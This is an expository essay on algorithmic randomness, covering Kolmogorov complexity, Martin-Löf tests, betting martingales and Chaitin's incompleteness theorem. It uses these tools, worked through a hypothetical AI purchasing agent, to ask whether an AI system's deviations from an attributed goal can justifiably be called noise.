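# Algorithmic randomness and the claim that an AI system's deviations from a goal are noise

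## What a goal attribution leaves unexplained

Algorithmic randomness is the branch of mathematics that studies what it means for a sequence of symbols to have no pattern. A long sequence has a pattern if some much shorter computer program prints it. People often say that an AI system pursues a goal, find that the goal predicts most of what the system does, and call the rest noise. They usually mean that the rest has no pattern worth looking for, but there are mathematical limits on how far anyone can know this.

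A goal attribution is a statement that a system pursues a certain goal. People make such statements to predict what a system will choose, whether it is a chess program, a thermostat, an animal or another person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as if it had beliefs and wants, and working out what it would then do. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives the example of an AI agent (a program that acts on its own towards some end) that books the wrong flight. Even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

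Attributing a goal to a system has practical appeal because nobody can test the system in every situation it will meet. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, argue that when a system behaves as if it had a goal, observers have reasonable grounds for predicting what it will do in new situations, including ones where thorough safety testing isn't possible. They also prove that these predictions have limits, because two internal models of the world can agree with everything on record and still lead to opposite choices once the surroundings change. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. On their view, a high score shows only that a formal model fits the system well.

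### A purchasing agent and its misses

A hypothetical AI agent buys supplies for a company. For each purchase, it chooses between two offers of the same item at different prices. The company logs 1,000 of these choices, along with both prices for each. An analyst reads the log and proposes the goal attribution "it minimises cost", which predicts that the agent will take the cheaper offer. The prediction is right for 900 choices and wrong for 100.

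The example is invented, but its miss rate is realistic. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave AI models a mock shop page on which the products were identical except that one cost slightly less. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one about 9% of the time.

The residual records which choices departed from the prediction, with a 0 for each correct prediction and a 1 for each miss. The agent's residual is a string of 1,000 digits, 100 of them ones. Anyone who has the offers, the goal attribution and the residual can reconstruct every choice by picking the cheaper offer where the residual has a 0 and the other offer where it has a 1.

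This gives two ways of writing down what the agent did. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the raw record of 1,000 two-way choices takes 1,000 bits. The alternative is a two-part description, which first states a rule and then lists what the rule gets wrong. (Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, describes a smudged print of black bars this way, as the bars plus a list of exceptional dots.) The rule here is short, so nearly all of the cost lies in the list of misses. The number of ways to place 100 misses among 1,000 choices is

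1000! / (100! × 900!) ≈ 6.4 × 10¹³⁹.

If the sender and receiver agree on a numbering of all these arrangements, the sender only has to transmit one number, which takes log₂(6.4 × 10¹³⁹) ≈ 464 bits. If the receiver doesn't already know that there were 100 misses, stating the count takes about 10 more bits. The two-part description is therefore shorter than the raw record as long as the rule itself takes fewer than about 526 bits, and a rule that compares two prices fits easily within that limit.

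A handier formula comes close to the exact count. Shalizi (2009), in *Algorithmic Information and Randomness*, a set of lecture slides, bounds the cost of a string of length n with a proportion p of ones by nH(p), plus a term that becomes negligible for long strings, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 this gives H = 0.469, or 469 bits for the whole log.

In this simple case, the number of bits the goal saves also measures how goal-directed the agent is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better a goal predicts its choices than a coin toss would. Their example is a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. On a logarithmic scale, the best prediction from the goal scores −0.50 and the coin toss −0.69, so the mouse gets 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.37 for an agent that takes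 the cheaper offer with probability 0.9. That is 0.53 bits per choice, or 531 bits over the log, which matches the saving of 1,000 minus 469.

### Where the noise comes in

Taken literally, "it minimises cost" means that the agent never picks the more expensive offer, so a single miss refutes it. People who attribute goals therefore add a noise model, which is the probability distribution they say the residual comes from. The simplest noise model for the purchasing agent assumes that it misses with probability 10% on each choice, independently of the others.

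Other noise models make different predictions about when the agent misses. MacDermott and colleagues mention an "ε-greedy" model used earlier by Orseau and colleagues, in which the agent follows its goal except for a fixed fraction ε of the time, when it acts at random. With two offers, half of the random picks land on the cheaper one anyway, so a 10% miss rate means an ε of 20%. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice depends on how much better it is than the alternative. The agent picks option 1 over option 2 with probability logistic(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the values of the options and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better one. If value means money saved, this agent misses mostly when the two prices are close.

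Researchers have good reasons for adding noise models. Methods that infer a goal from behaviour originally assumed that the behaviour was optimal, and random models of choice were a way to relax that assumption, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes. But researchers then choose the noise model before seeing the data. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), for example, tries to infer an agent's goal from its path, and assumes that the agent follows a nearly shortest route with some noise and that the separate sources of noise are independent. In a neighbouring field, the training of language models on people's judgements, Horter, Markham and colleagues object to the usual practice with the Boltzmann model in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). They point out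 that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform random noise, when many departures are systematic biases.

### Programs and their length

Asking whether a residual has a pattern beyond its miss rate requires a general definition of a description. A program that prints a given string and then stops is a complete description of that string. The program itself is a finite list of instructions, stored as a string of bits. The description language is the programming language used to write these programs and measure their length. It should be universal, meaning that a machine running it can imitate any other machine when given a suitable translator. Most ordinary programming languages are universal if we ignore memory limits.

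A program can print any residual by quoting all 1,000 digits, which takes 1,000 bits plus a few for the print instruction. If the residual has 100 misses, a program of about 464 bits plus some fixed overhead can also print it, by looking it up by number in the list of arrangements. The length of the shortest program that prints the string is its Kolmogorov complexity, written K. Whether K is far below 464 depends on where the misses fall, which the miss rate doesn't show.

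Consider three versions of the agent, each with 100 misses in 1,000 choices.

- **Residual A.** A physical chance device, say a counter of radioactive decays, gives every choice an independent 10% probability of a miss. In this log the misses happened to number exactly 100.
- **Residual B.** The agent misses on every tenth choice: the 10th, the 20th, and so on up to the 1,000th.
- **Residual C.** A pseudorandom generator places the misses. This is a short program that expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long output that looks random. Here the seed has 32 bits. The generator uses it to shuffle the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the first 100 numbers in the shuffled order become the misses.

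The list of 464 bits is very probably close to the shortest possible description for A, but a one-line program can replace the list for B. In *Probability and Randomness*, Eagle discusses a similar example from the mathematician Richard von Mises, in which large milestones stand at regular intervals among small ones along a road. After passing nine small stones in a row, a traveller can always predict that the next will be large.

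C is a less obvious case. Its 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion of the roughly 10¹⁴⁰ possible arrangements, and the seed and the generator together determine every miss. The program for C is shorter than the list if the code for the generator and the shuffle fits into about 432 bits, which depends on the programming language. A longer log favors the program, because the list grows by almost half a bit with each further choice while the generator stays the same size.

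### Three things "noise" can mean

In one sense, noise is what the observer cannot predict, so it is relative to the observer. *Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle 2005) proposes understanding randomness itself as a special case of unpredictability. The misses in C are noise to an analyst who has only the log, but not to the engineer who wrote the generator and kept the seed. Even the misses in B are noise to someone who never thinks of counting to ten.

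In another sense, noise is whatever a chance mechanism caused. Quantum events such as radioactive decay are the best candidates, and of the three residuals only A has a cause of this kind. The encyclopedia entry *Chance versus Randomness* argues that chance belongs to the process behind an event and cannot be inferred from the event alone. A coin that somebody placed heads up looks just like one that landed that way. The same holds for whole sequences. Under the model of independent misses at 10%, any particular residual with 100 misses has probability 0.1¹⁰⁰ × 0.9⁹⁰⁰, about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹, whether it is the neat string in B or the most jumbled one. A chance device could have produced B. That would be astonishing, but explaining why it is more astonishing than any other outcome of equal probability requires some theory of pattern.

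In the last meaning, noise is whatever does not matter to the question at hand. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, uses the word for what remains after a scientist subtracts a pattern from the data, a component "not currently of interest". The remainder need not be an error or a product of chance. If the company wants a rough forecast of next year's spending, the exact positions of the misses hardly matter, so all three residuals are noise in this sense.

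Irrelevant data can have a very strong pattern. For years the Parkes radio telescope in Australia picked up short pulses, known as perytons, which cast doubt on some apparent signals from deep space. Creel and Colaço recount in *What's the Signal?* that the pulses came from a microwave oven in the break room when someone opened its door while it was still running. Astronomers wanted to get rid of the perytons, even though the pattern was stronger and more stable than that of the signals they were looking for.

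The claim that an AI system's deviations from a goal are noise, at least in the sense of being unpredictable, needs evidence from many cases. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that a single decision can reveal a bias, but that nobody can identify noise in a single judgement, because noise is a statistical property of many judgements. An analyst who dismisses one odd purchase as noise is therefore making a claim about all of the system's deviations from the goal.

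### The argument for mere noise

Spelled out, the analyst's reasoning about the purchasing agent runs as follows.

1. The goal "minimise cost" predicts most of the agent's choices.
2. The misses pass the tests that the analyst tried.
3. What passes those tests has no pattern.
4. What has no pattern serves no further goal.

So the misses are mere noise.

Premise 1 looks safe because it is a count, and 900 hits is far more than the 500 or so that coin tosses would give. But the count leaves out prices, so the 100 misses might include the most expensive purchases in the log.

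Premise 2 is also a report, but its worth depends entirely on the tests. If the analyst checks only whether the miss rate stays steady from one hundred choices to the next, Residual B passes, with exactly 10 misses in every 100. It fails a test that counts neighbouring pairs of misses, because it has none. If 100 misses fell at random, about ten such pairs would turn up on average, and the probability of none would be roughly 1 in 60,000. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found a real case of this problem with AI shoppers. When experimenters balance the order of two products, an agent that always takes the first one listed chooses each product half the time, so it looks indifferent. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested, took the first option in about 97% of trials.

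Premise 3 looks much weaker. Residual C has a pattern by construction, yet it will pass the usual checks on frequencies, gaps and neighbouring pairs if its generator is decent. The analyst could have tried more or better tests, but it is unclear whether any list of tests would be enough, or what "no pattern" means for a string of only 1,000 digits.

Premise 4 looks weak for a different reason: it infers a fact about purposes from a fact about a string. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives three reasons why an agent that intends a result may still depart from the best way of reaching it. Its training may have stopped too early, it may have trained in an environment slightly different from the real one, or it may be trading the goal off against others. For example, the purchasing agent might generally save money but favour one seller. It would then miss the lowest price whenever that seller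 charges more, and if this happens haphazardly, the preference can't be detected from the 0s and 1s alone. An agent might also deliberately buy from the more expensive seller at random moments to compare delivery times. And B, though regular, might come from a bug that swaps two price fields on every tenth order and serves no goal.

Tests on a residual bear most directly on whether an observer can predict the misses, but calling the misses "mere noise" also implies that they do not matter. An analyst could be right that nobody at the company can predict the next miss and still be wrong to ignore the hundred already in the log.

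## Two definitions of a patternless sequence

The analyst's argument assumed that a residual which passes the tests has no pattern. Mathematicians have made "no pattern" precise in two ways. Under one definition, a sequence has no pattern if it passes every test a computer program could carry out. Under the other, it has no pattern if no program much shorter than the sequence prints it. Exactly the same infinite sequences satisfy both definitions.

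### Collectives and selection rules

In the eighteenth century, d'Alembert, Condorcet and Laplace debated whether letters on a table could spell CONSTANTINOPOLITANENSIBUS by chance, given that every other arrangement is just as improbable. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) traces the question from that debate to the 1970s.

Richard von Mises proposed a definition of random sequences in 1919. He called them collectives and wanted them to be the basic objects of probability theory, as lines and planes are in geometry. A collective is an infinite sequence in which the share of ones approaches a limit, and this limit stays the same in any subsequence picked out by a selection rule. A selection rule determines whether to include each term based only on the terms before it. The second condition is meant to ensure that no gambler can beat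 the odds by choosing when to bet.

Residual B, in which the purchasing agent misses on every tenth choice, fails this definition if it continues forever. Its overall miss rate is 10%, but the rule "take each choice that follows nine hits in a row" selects only misses, so the miss rate in that subsequence is 100%.

Von Mises didn't say which selection rules count. If every rule counts, including rules that nobody could write down, then no collectives exist, because for any sequence some rule picks exactly the 1s. Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that collectives do exist if the rules are countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed allowing only the rules that a computer program can apply. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) credits Church with the first precise definition of a random sequence.

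By then Jean Ville had already found a serious flaw. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads should keep moving above and below one half. Ville showed that for any countable list of selection rules, the share of heads in some collective approaches one half from one side only. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that this happens in Wald's own method of building collectives. For a short list of rules, we sort the positions in the sequence into classes according to which rules would select them, then fill each class with 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Each rule selects some of these classes whole, so in the long run half the terms it selects are ones. But at every point, each class has at least as many ones as zeros, so the whole sequence does too. A similar construction produces a log in which the agent's misses never drop below 10% of the choices so far, although the miss rate among the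 choices selected by each rule is 10%.

Wald protested that people who had attacked collectives for excluding too many sequences were now attacking them for excluding too few. But their objection still held, because a sequence that leans to one side forever has a pattern, and requiring stable frequencies doesn't rule it out.

### Martin-Löf's tests

Requiring a random sequence to obey every law of probability, rather than only the laws about frequencies, would rule out every sequence. For any infinite sequence y, a sequence drawn at random differs from y with probability 1, so "differs from y" is a law of probability, and y breaks it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why the early definitions failed.

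Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who had spent a year in Moscow with Andrei Kolmogorov, kept the demand but limited it to laws that a program could check. Because there are only countably many programs, plenty of sequences still count as random. In *The Definition of Random Sequences* (1966), he took the idea of a test from ordinary statistics, where a researcher rejects a hypothesis if the data fall in a region that is very improbable under it.

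A Martin-Löf test is a series of such regions, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, that meets two requirements:

- A single program lists the contents of all the regions. For each k it prints finite strings one after another, and U_k consists of all the infinite sequences that begin with one of those strings.
- Under the noise model, the probability of U_k is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

A sequence fails the test if it lies in every region. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as rejection at every level of significance. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a noise model if it passes every Martin-Löf test for that model.

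It is easy to build a test that Residual B fails. Let the region U_k contain the sequences that begin with k blocks of nine hits and a miss. When misses are independent and have probability 10%, one such block has probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039, or about 2⁻⁴·⁶⁹. The probability of k blocks in a row is then about 2⁻⁴·⁶⁹ᵏ, which is well below the definition's limit of 2⁻ᵏ. Residual B, continued forever, lies in every region and so fails the test.

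The program only has to list what is in each region. It may print strings forever, and nobody needs a way to tell that a given string will never appear. Martin-Löf called this the weakest requirement he could imagine, and noted that the tests statisticians use are much simpler.

He then proved that one test can do the work of all the others. The construction has two steps.

1. Go through all possible programs in order and run each of them as if it were listing a test. Accept each string it prints unless the string would push a region over its limit of 2⁻ᵏ, and stop accepting strings from that program once this happens. Every genuine test survives untouched, and whatever remains of the other programs is a test too.
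2. Build a new region U_k by joining region k + 1 of the first test, region k + 2 of the second, region k + 3 of the third and so on. The probabilities add up to at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ + … = 2⁻ᵏ, so the new regions also form a test.

A sequence that fails any test on the list lies in all of that test's regions, so it also lies in all the regions of the combined test, which is called the universal test. Test number i loses i levels of significance when the tests are combined. This makes no difference for an infinite sequence that fails the original test, because it fails at every level, but it could matter a great deal for a log of 1,000 choices.

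Because the universal test is a single test, the sequences that fail it have total probability zero. Almost every sequence the noise model could produce is therefore Martin-Löf random. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2020) adds that for fair coin tosses, all Martin-Löf random sequences satisfy the usual laws of probability, including the one that Ville's lopsided sequences violate.

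### Always relative to a noise model

Textbooks usually give these definitions for a fair coin. Martin-Löf extended them in the same paper to any probability distribution that a program can calculate, and Bienvenu and Merkle, in *Constructive equivalence relations on computable probability measures*, note that the rival definitions of randomness extend in the same way. For the purchasing agent, the probability of a residual x with n choices and s misses is

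P(x) = 0.1ˢ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ˢ.

The extension is essential here because even Residual A, which came from radioactive decay, has an obvious pattern when judged as a series of fair coin tosses: it contains nine times as many zeros as ones. *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) reports that every attempt to define randomness absolutely, without reference to a probability distribution, has failed. An analyst's claim that the misses are random is therefore incomplete until the analyst specifies a noise model.

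### Betting against the noise model

Ville also had a remedy for the flaw he found. He replaced selection rules with betting strategies, in which the gambler chooses how much to stake as well as when. The gambler starts with one unit of money, can never stake more than the current capital, and receives odds that are fair under the noise model. When misses have probability 10%, a winning stake of 1 on a miss returns 10, and a winning stake of 1 on a hit returns 10/9. If d(x) is the gambler's capital after the string x, fairness means that

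d(x) = 0.9 × d(x followed by 0) + 0.1 × d(x followed by 1).

Mathematicians call such a capital function a martingale. A gambler who suspects that the agent misses on every tenth choice can bet everything on that pattern. Against Residual B, each block of ten choices multiplies the capital by (10/9)⁹ × 10 ≈ 25.8, and the whole log multiplies it by about 2⁴⁶⁹. A gambler who isn't sure of the pattern can divide the money equally among a thousand strategies, including this one, and still finish with more than 2⁴⁵⁹ times the starting capital.

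Around 1970 Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no effective betting strategy makes unlimited money on it. "Effective" here means that a program can produce increasing lower bounds that converge to the gambler's capital.

Ville had also shown that every such betting strategy is equivalent to a rival probability distribution. If the rival gives the string x probability Q(x), the gambler's capital after x is Q(x)/P(x). So anyone who claims to see a pattern in the misses can state it as a rival noise model and calculate what betting on it would have won. Suppose the agent had missed 150 times instead of 100. A gambler who bet on a miss rate of 15% rather than 10% would have multiplied the stake by about 200,000, regardless of where the misses fell in the log.

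That gambler would have shown only that the rate was wrong. Martin-Löf offered a version of the definition that doesn't assume a rate. He saw no reason why the bias of a real, imperfect coin should be a number that a program can calculate, so he required only that the ones be located at random. A test of this type compares a string only with other strings that have the same number of ones, and U_k may contain at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of those strings. This suits the analyst, who got the figure of 10% from the log itself. The analyst then asks whether the agent's residual stands out among the 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ arrangements of 100 misses in 1,000 choices. Martin-Löf could also prove that the share of ones in such a random sequence converges to a limit, which von Mises had to assume.

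### Kolmogorov complexity

The definition by compression dates from the 1960s, when three people arrived at it independently. Ray Solomonoff wanted a theory of prediction. Kolmogorov wanted a definition of randomness for finite strings, though his 1965 article mentions it only in one sentence at the end. Gregory Chaitin recalls that when he entered high school in 1962, he suggested in an essay that a string is random if no program shorter than the string produces it.

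In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, the length of its shortest program, is

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

Here U is the universal machine that runs the programs. The definition requires that no program be the beginning of another, so that U can tell where each one ends. The choice of U changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, and no general procedure can compute K, but neither fact affects the argument below.

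Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves because there aren't enough short programs. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 strings shorter than n − k bits, and each of these can serve as a program for at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. Among strings of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Shalizi uses the same count to show that at most a fraction 2⁻ⁿᐟ² of strings can shrink to half their length, which is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ for strings of 1,000 bits.

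This count treats all strings as equally likely, as they are for a fair coin. For other noise models, the benchmark is the string's length under the best code for that distribution, not the length of the string itself. That code uses about −log₂ P(x) bits for a string of probability P(x), so likely strings get short codes. Under the agent's noise model, a hit takes 0.152 bits and a miss takes 3.32 bits. A residual with 900 hits and 100 misses therefore takes 469 bits in total, the same figure the entropy formula gives.

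The randomness deficiency of a residual is the number of bits by which its shortest program beats this benchmark:

deficiency(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x).

A deficiency near zero means the noise model already describes the residual about as briefly as possible. If the deficiency is large, some program gives a much shorter description by using a regularity that the noise model leaves out.

### Compression as a significance test

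If the noise model is right, the probability that a residual has a deficiency of k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Shalizi gives this result for fair coin tosses, as do Finzi and colleagues, and the proof for any noise model takes only a few lines.

Imagine feeding a machine with coin tosses until they spell out a complete program. The tosses spell out a particular program of length L with probability 2⁻ᴸ. Since no program is the beginning of another, these events exclude each other, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. In particular, the sum of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ over all strings x is at most 1. Now take the strings whose deficiency is at least k. For each of them −log₂ P(x) ≥ K(x) + k, which is the same as

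P(x) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ × 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾.

Adding this up over all such strings gives a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ.

If the noise model is right, the probability that some program describes the agent's residual in 449 bits or fewer, saving at least 20 bits against the benchmark of 469, is roughly one in a million (1 in 2²⁰). This is not the probability that the noise model is right. An analyst with strong independent evidence for the model, such as a wiring diagram that shows a decay counter, could reasonably require a saving of more than 20 bits before rejecting it.

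The compression test needs no separate correction for the number of patterns tried, which is a great advantage over the analyst's list of checks on frequencies and gaps. Someone who runs a million different checks should expect about one of them to give a one-in-a-million result by luck, and statisticians have to correct for this. In the compression test, the bound of 2⁻ᵏ covers all programs at once, so the analyst may look for patterns in any way and for any length of time after seeing the data. The only requirement is that the program be complete, including whatever rule and settings the analyst found. Specifying one rule out of a million takes about 20 bits, which cancels the advantage of having tried so many.

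The test also doesn't require knowing K. Any program that prints the residual has a length of at least K, so the shortest program saves at least as much as that program does. But the analyst has to fix the description language before looking at the data, because a language designed afterwards could contain a one-letter command for this residual.

### The three residuals again

Residual B fails the compression test. The Python program print('0000000001'*100) has 23 characters, so with one more to mark the end and 8 bits per character, it takes 192 bits. That saves 277 bits, which has a probability of less than one in 10⁸³ under the noise model. The absence of neighbouring misses in B had a probability of about one in 60,000, which corresponds to 16 bits. Both tests detect the regularity, but the compression test measures nearly all of it.

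Residual A came from a device that is assumed to obey the noise model. Before the log existed, the probability that it would have a deficiency of 20 bits or more was below one in a million. If someone found a 440-bit program for it, it would be sensible to suspect a problem with the counter.

Residual C, which a pseudorandom generator with a 32-bit seed produced, is harder to judge because the result depends on the length of the log. A Python program can seed the built-in generator, draw 100 positions out of 1,000 and print the residual. Written compactly, the program takes about 110 characters, or roughly 900 bits. That is much longer than the 469-bit benchmark, so on this evidence C counts as random. With 10,000 choices and 1,000 misses, the benchmark rises to 4,690 bits while the program hardly grows, so the program is about 3,800 bits shorter. The agent works the same way in both cases,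 but the shorter log contains too little data for a description of the mechanism to be shorter than the benchmark.

A test designed for this generator gives stronger evidence against the noise model, even on the short log. The generator can produce at most 2³² different residuals, one for each seed, and each has probability 2⁻⁴⁶⁹ under the noise model. Together they have probability at most 2⁻⁴³⁷, and C is one of them. An analyst who suspected this generator before seeing the log could reject the noise model with very high confidence. An analyst who found it after a long search would also have to count the generator's description, which brings the total back to 900 bits.

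### The Levin–Schnorr theorem

Residual C also shows why the definitions by tests and by compression agree. A test collects strings into a set of small probability. If a program can list the set, a string's place in the list can serve as a short description of the string, just as a 32-bit seed describes one output of the generator.

The proof has two directions. Suppose first that a sequence is compressible. A program can list all strings with a deficiency of at least k by running every possible program in parallel and recording each string that a short enough program outputs. These strings have a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the lists form a Martin-Löf test, and a sequence whose deficiency grows without limit fails it. Now suppose that a sequence fails some Martin-Löf test. Its beginnings appear in the lists for smaller and smaller regions. Strings in a region of probability 2⁻ᵏ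 can be given codes almost k bits shorter than the benchmark, so the deficiency of the sequence's beginnings grows without limit.

The result is the Levin–Schnorr theorem, which Leonid Levin and Schnorr proved independently in the early 1970s. An infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every n, the first n digits satisfy

K(x₁…xₙ) ≥ −log₂ P(x₁…xₙ) − c.

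In other words, the deficiency never exceeds some fixed bound, however long the sequence runs. For a fair coin, the right-hand side is n − c. Levin's own criterion, which he described in a letter to Kolmogorov, covers every noise model that a program can calculate and uses a slightly different measure of program length.

The theorem depends on the condition that no program may be the beginning of another. Martin-Löf first tried to define random infinite sequences by compression without this condition, and found that no sequence qualified, because every infinite sequence has infinitely many beginnings whose complexity, measured without the condition, falls short of their length n by at least log₂ n bits. Roughly speaking, a program's length carries information, which can be used without extra bits unless the program has to mark its own end. Chaitin later proposed the version with the condition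 as a new definition of randomness. Schnorr, who refereed the paper, replied that it was equivalent to Martin-Löf's eventual definition.

### No finite log is Martin-Löf random

Terwijn notes in *The Mathematical Foundations of Randomness* that the theory has two forms, one for finite objects and one for infinite ones. Martin-Löf randomness belongs to the second, which limits its use in claims about an actual log, which is finite.

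Whether a sequence is Martin-Löf random never depends on its first 1,000 digits. If a decay counter supplies every digit of Residual B after the thousandth, the resulting sequence is almost certainly Martin-Löf random, with a constant c large enough to allow for the regular opening. Residual A followed by endless zeros is not random. The statement "the agent's residual is Martin-Löf random" is therefore neither true nor false of 1,000 logged choices, because it could apply only to an infinite log, which nobody will ever have.

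A finite log instead has a deficiency, which is a matter of degree. Finzi and colleagues call a string c-random if its deficiency is below c, but someone has to choose c, and no value is a natural choice. Martin-Löf turned to infinite sequences partly to avoid such arbitrary constants. Kolmogorov was interested in finite sequences, and wrote in 1963 that a notion of frequency based on infinitely many trials contributes nothing to real problems, "where we have always to deal with a finite number of trials". Kolmogorov's finite theory is the useful one for the purchasing agent, even though it gives a number of bits instead of a yes or no.

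### Rival definitions

Mathematicians have not settled on a single definition even for infinite sequences. Schnorr thought Martin-Löf's was too strict. It counts a betting strategy as effective if a program can estimate its capital from below, and Schnorr asked why the program shouldn't have to estimate it from above too. He also pointed out that a gambler's winnings might grow too slowly for anyone ever to notice. Each objection leads to a looser definition. A sequence is computably random if no strategy whose capital a program can calculate to any precision makes unlimited money on it. It is Schnorr random if no such strategy makes money at a rate that a program can guarantee in advance. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse is true.

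Other mathematicians have studied stricter definitions. *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour* (2016) explains that a 2-random sequence is Martin-Löf random even relative to the halting problem, meaning that the tests may use a perfect oracle for which programs eventually stop. The binary digits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a universal machine stops when coin tosses supply its program, are Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. They are not 2-random, because Ω is clearly defined and anyone with the oracle could calculate it digit by digit. Whether Ω has a pattern therefore depends on the resources allowed for finding one.

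Many specialists still treat Martin-Löf's definition as the central one. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) says this is because the sequences the definition counts as random behave as people intuitively expect. Some specialists hold that it captures the true notion of randomness, a claim known as the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis, which the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye defended in the 1990s. *Randomness* (2015) compares this thesis to the Church–Turing thesis, which identifies what people can calculate by a fixed procedure with what a computer can calculate. Neither thesis is a mathematical statement that anyone could prove or refute. The best argument for the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis is that definitions based on tests, betting and compression all pick out the same sequences, even though they start from different ideas.

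Christopher Porter rejects this argument. *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016) argues against the thesis and its relatives, and adds that a definition shouldn't be judged by how well it fits an intuitive conception of randomness. Porter's later article, *The Equivalence of Definitions of Algorithmic Randomness* (2021), denies that the agreement between definitions is evidence that they capture such a conception. This objection has some force because computable randomness, one of the looser definitions, also has an intuitive motivation but picks out different sequences.

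An older worry is that no definition of randomness could be final. In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, Chaitin recalls an argument by the French mathematician Émile Borel. For any definition of randomness for numbers with N digits, there is a first number that satisfies it. Being first makes that number special, so it seems not to be random, and a stricter definition has to exclude it. But the stricter definition also has a first number, so the same problem recurs.

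The dispute matters little for the agent. If a program determines every miss, a gambler who has the program can stake everything on each next digit and multiply the capital by at least 10/9 every time. The gambler knows this growth rate in advance, so the sequence fails even Schnorr's loose definition, and therefore all the stricter ones. If the same mechanisms continued forever, residuals B and C would therefore be non-random under every definition discussed here, while residual A would be random under all of them with probability 1.

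## Why no method can certify that a residual has no pattern

The compression test can show that a residual has a pattern. But an analyst who wants to call the misses noise needs a proof that no short program prints them, and no general method can provide that proof.

### Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable

The proof adapts a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" has 57 letters, yet it seems to define that integer. We can blame this contradiction on the vague word "definable". If we replace phrases with programs, the vagueness disappears, and the contradiction refutes the assumption that some program can compute K.

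1. Assume that there is a program which takes any string, always stops, and returns the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose it is 100,000 bits long.
2. Write a search program that goes through all strings in order of length, uses the first program to find K for each, prints the first string with K above one million, and stops.
3. The search must succeed, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer.
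4. The search program consists of the first program, a loop of perhaps 1,000 bits, and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. So it prints its string with a total length of about 101,000 bits.
5. But it chose that string because no program of a million bits or fewer prints it. This is a contradiction, so the program in step 1 cannot exist.

If the program for K and the loop together take c bits, a program that searches for a string with K above L takes about c + 2 log₂ L bits, including the bits that mark where L ends. For any c, this is less than L once L is large enough.

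The analyst cannot certify that the residual has no pattern by trying every program shorter than the agent's benchmark of 469 bits. Some of these programs stop after printing something else, and a few might print the residual, but others will still be running. A program that is still running might print the residual later or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs eventually stop. The analyst could run all of them in parallel and keep track of the shortest one that has printed the residual so far. The length of the shortest program found can only fall, and it eventually equals K, but the analyst cannot tell when that has happened.

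### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

No program can determine for every string whether it has a short program. In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that there is also a limit to proving that a particular string, such as a residual, has no short program.

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, precise enough for a program to check any proof. Standard set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out almost all of their work, is an example. By Chaitin's theorem, every consistent formal system that can verify the steps of a computation has a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any string x.

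The argument uses a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one that concludes "K(x) > L" for some specific x, then prints that x. Like the search program above, it is about c + 2 log₂ L bits long, where c now covers the proof checker and the axioms. For large enough L, this length is less than L. If the program found a proof for such an L, it would print x, so K(x) would be less than L. The system could confirm this by following the program's run step by step, and would then have proved both "K(x) > L" and its negation. A consistent system cannot do that, so the program never finds such a proof.

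A proof checker for set theory fits into a few hundred lines of code. Suppose it and the search loop take 100,000 bits. Then set theory cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity much above 100,000 bits. Yet nearly all long strings are far more complex than that, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Among strings of a million bits, fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ has a complexity below 900,000 bits.

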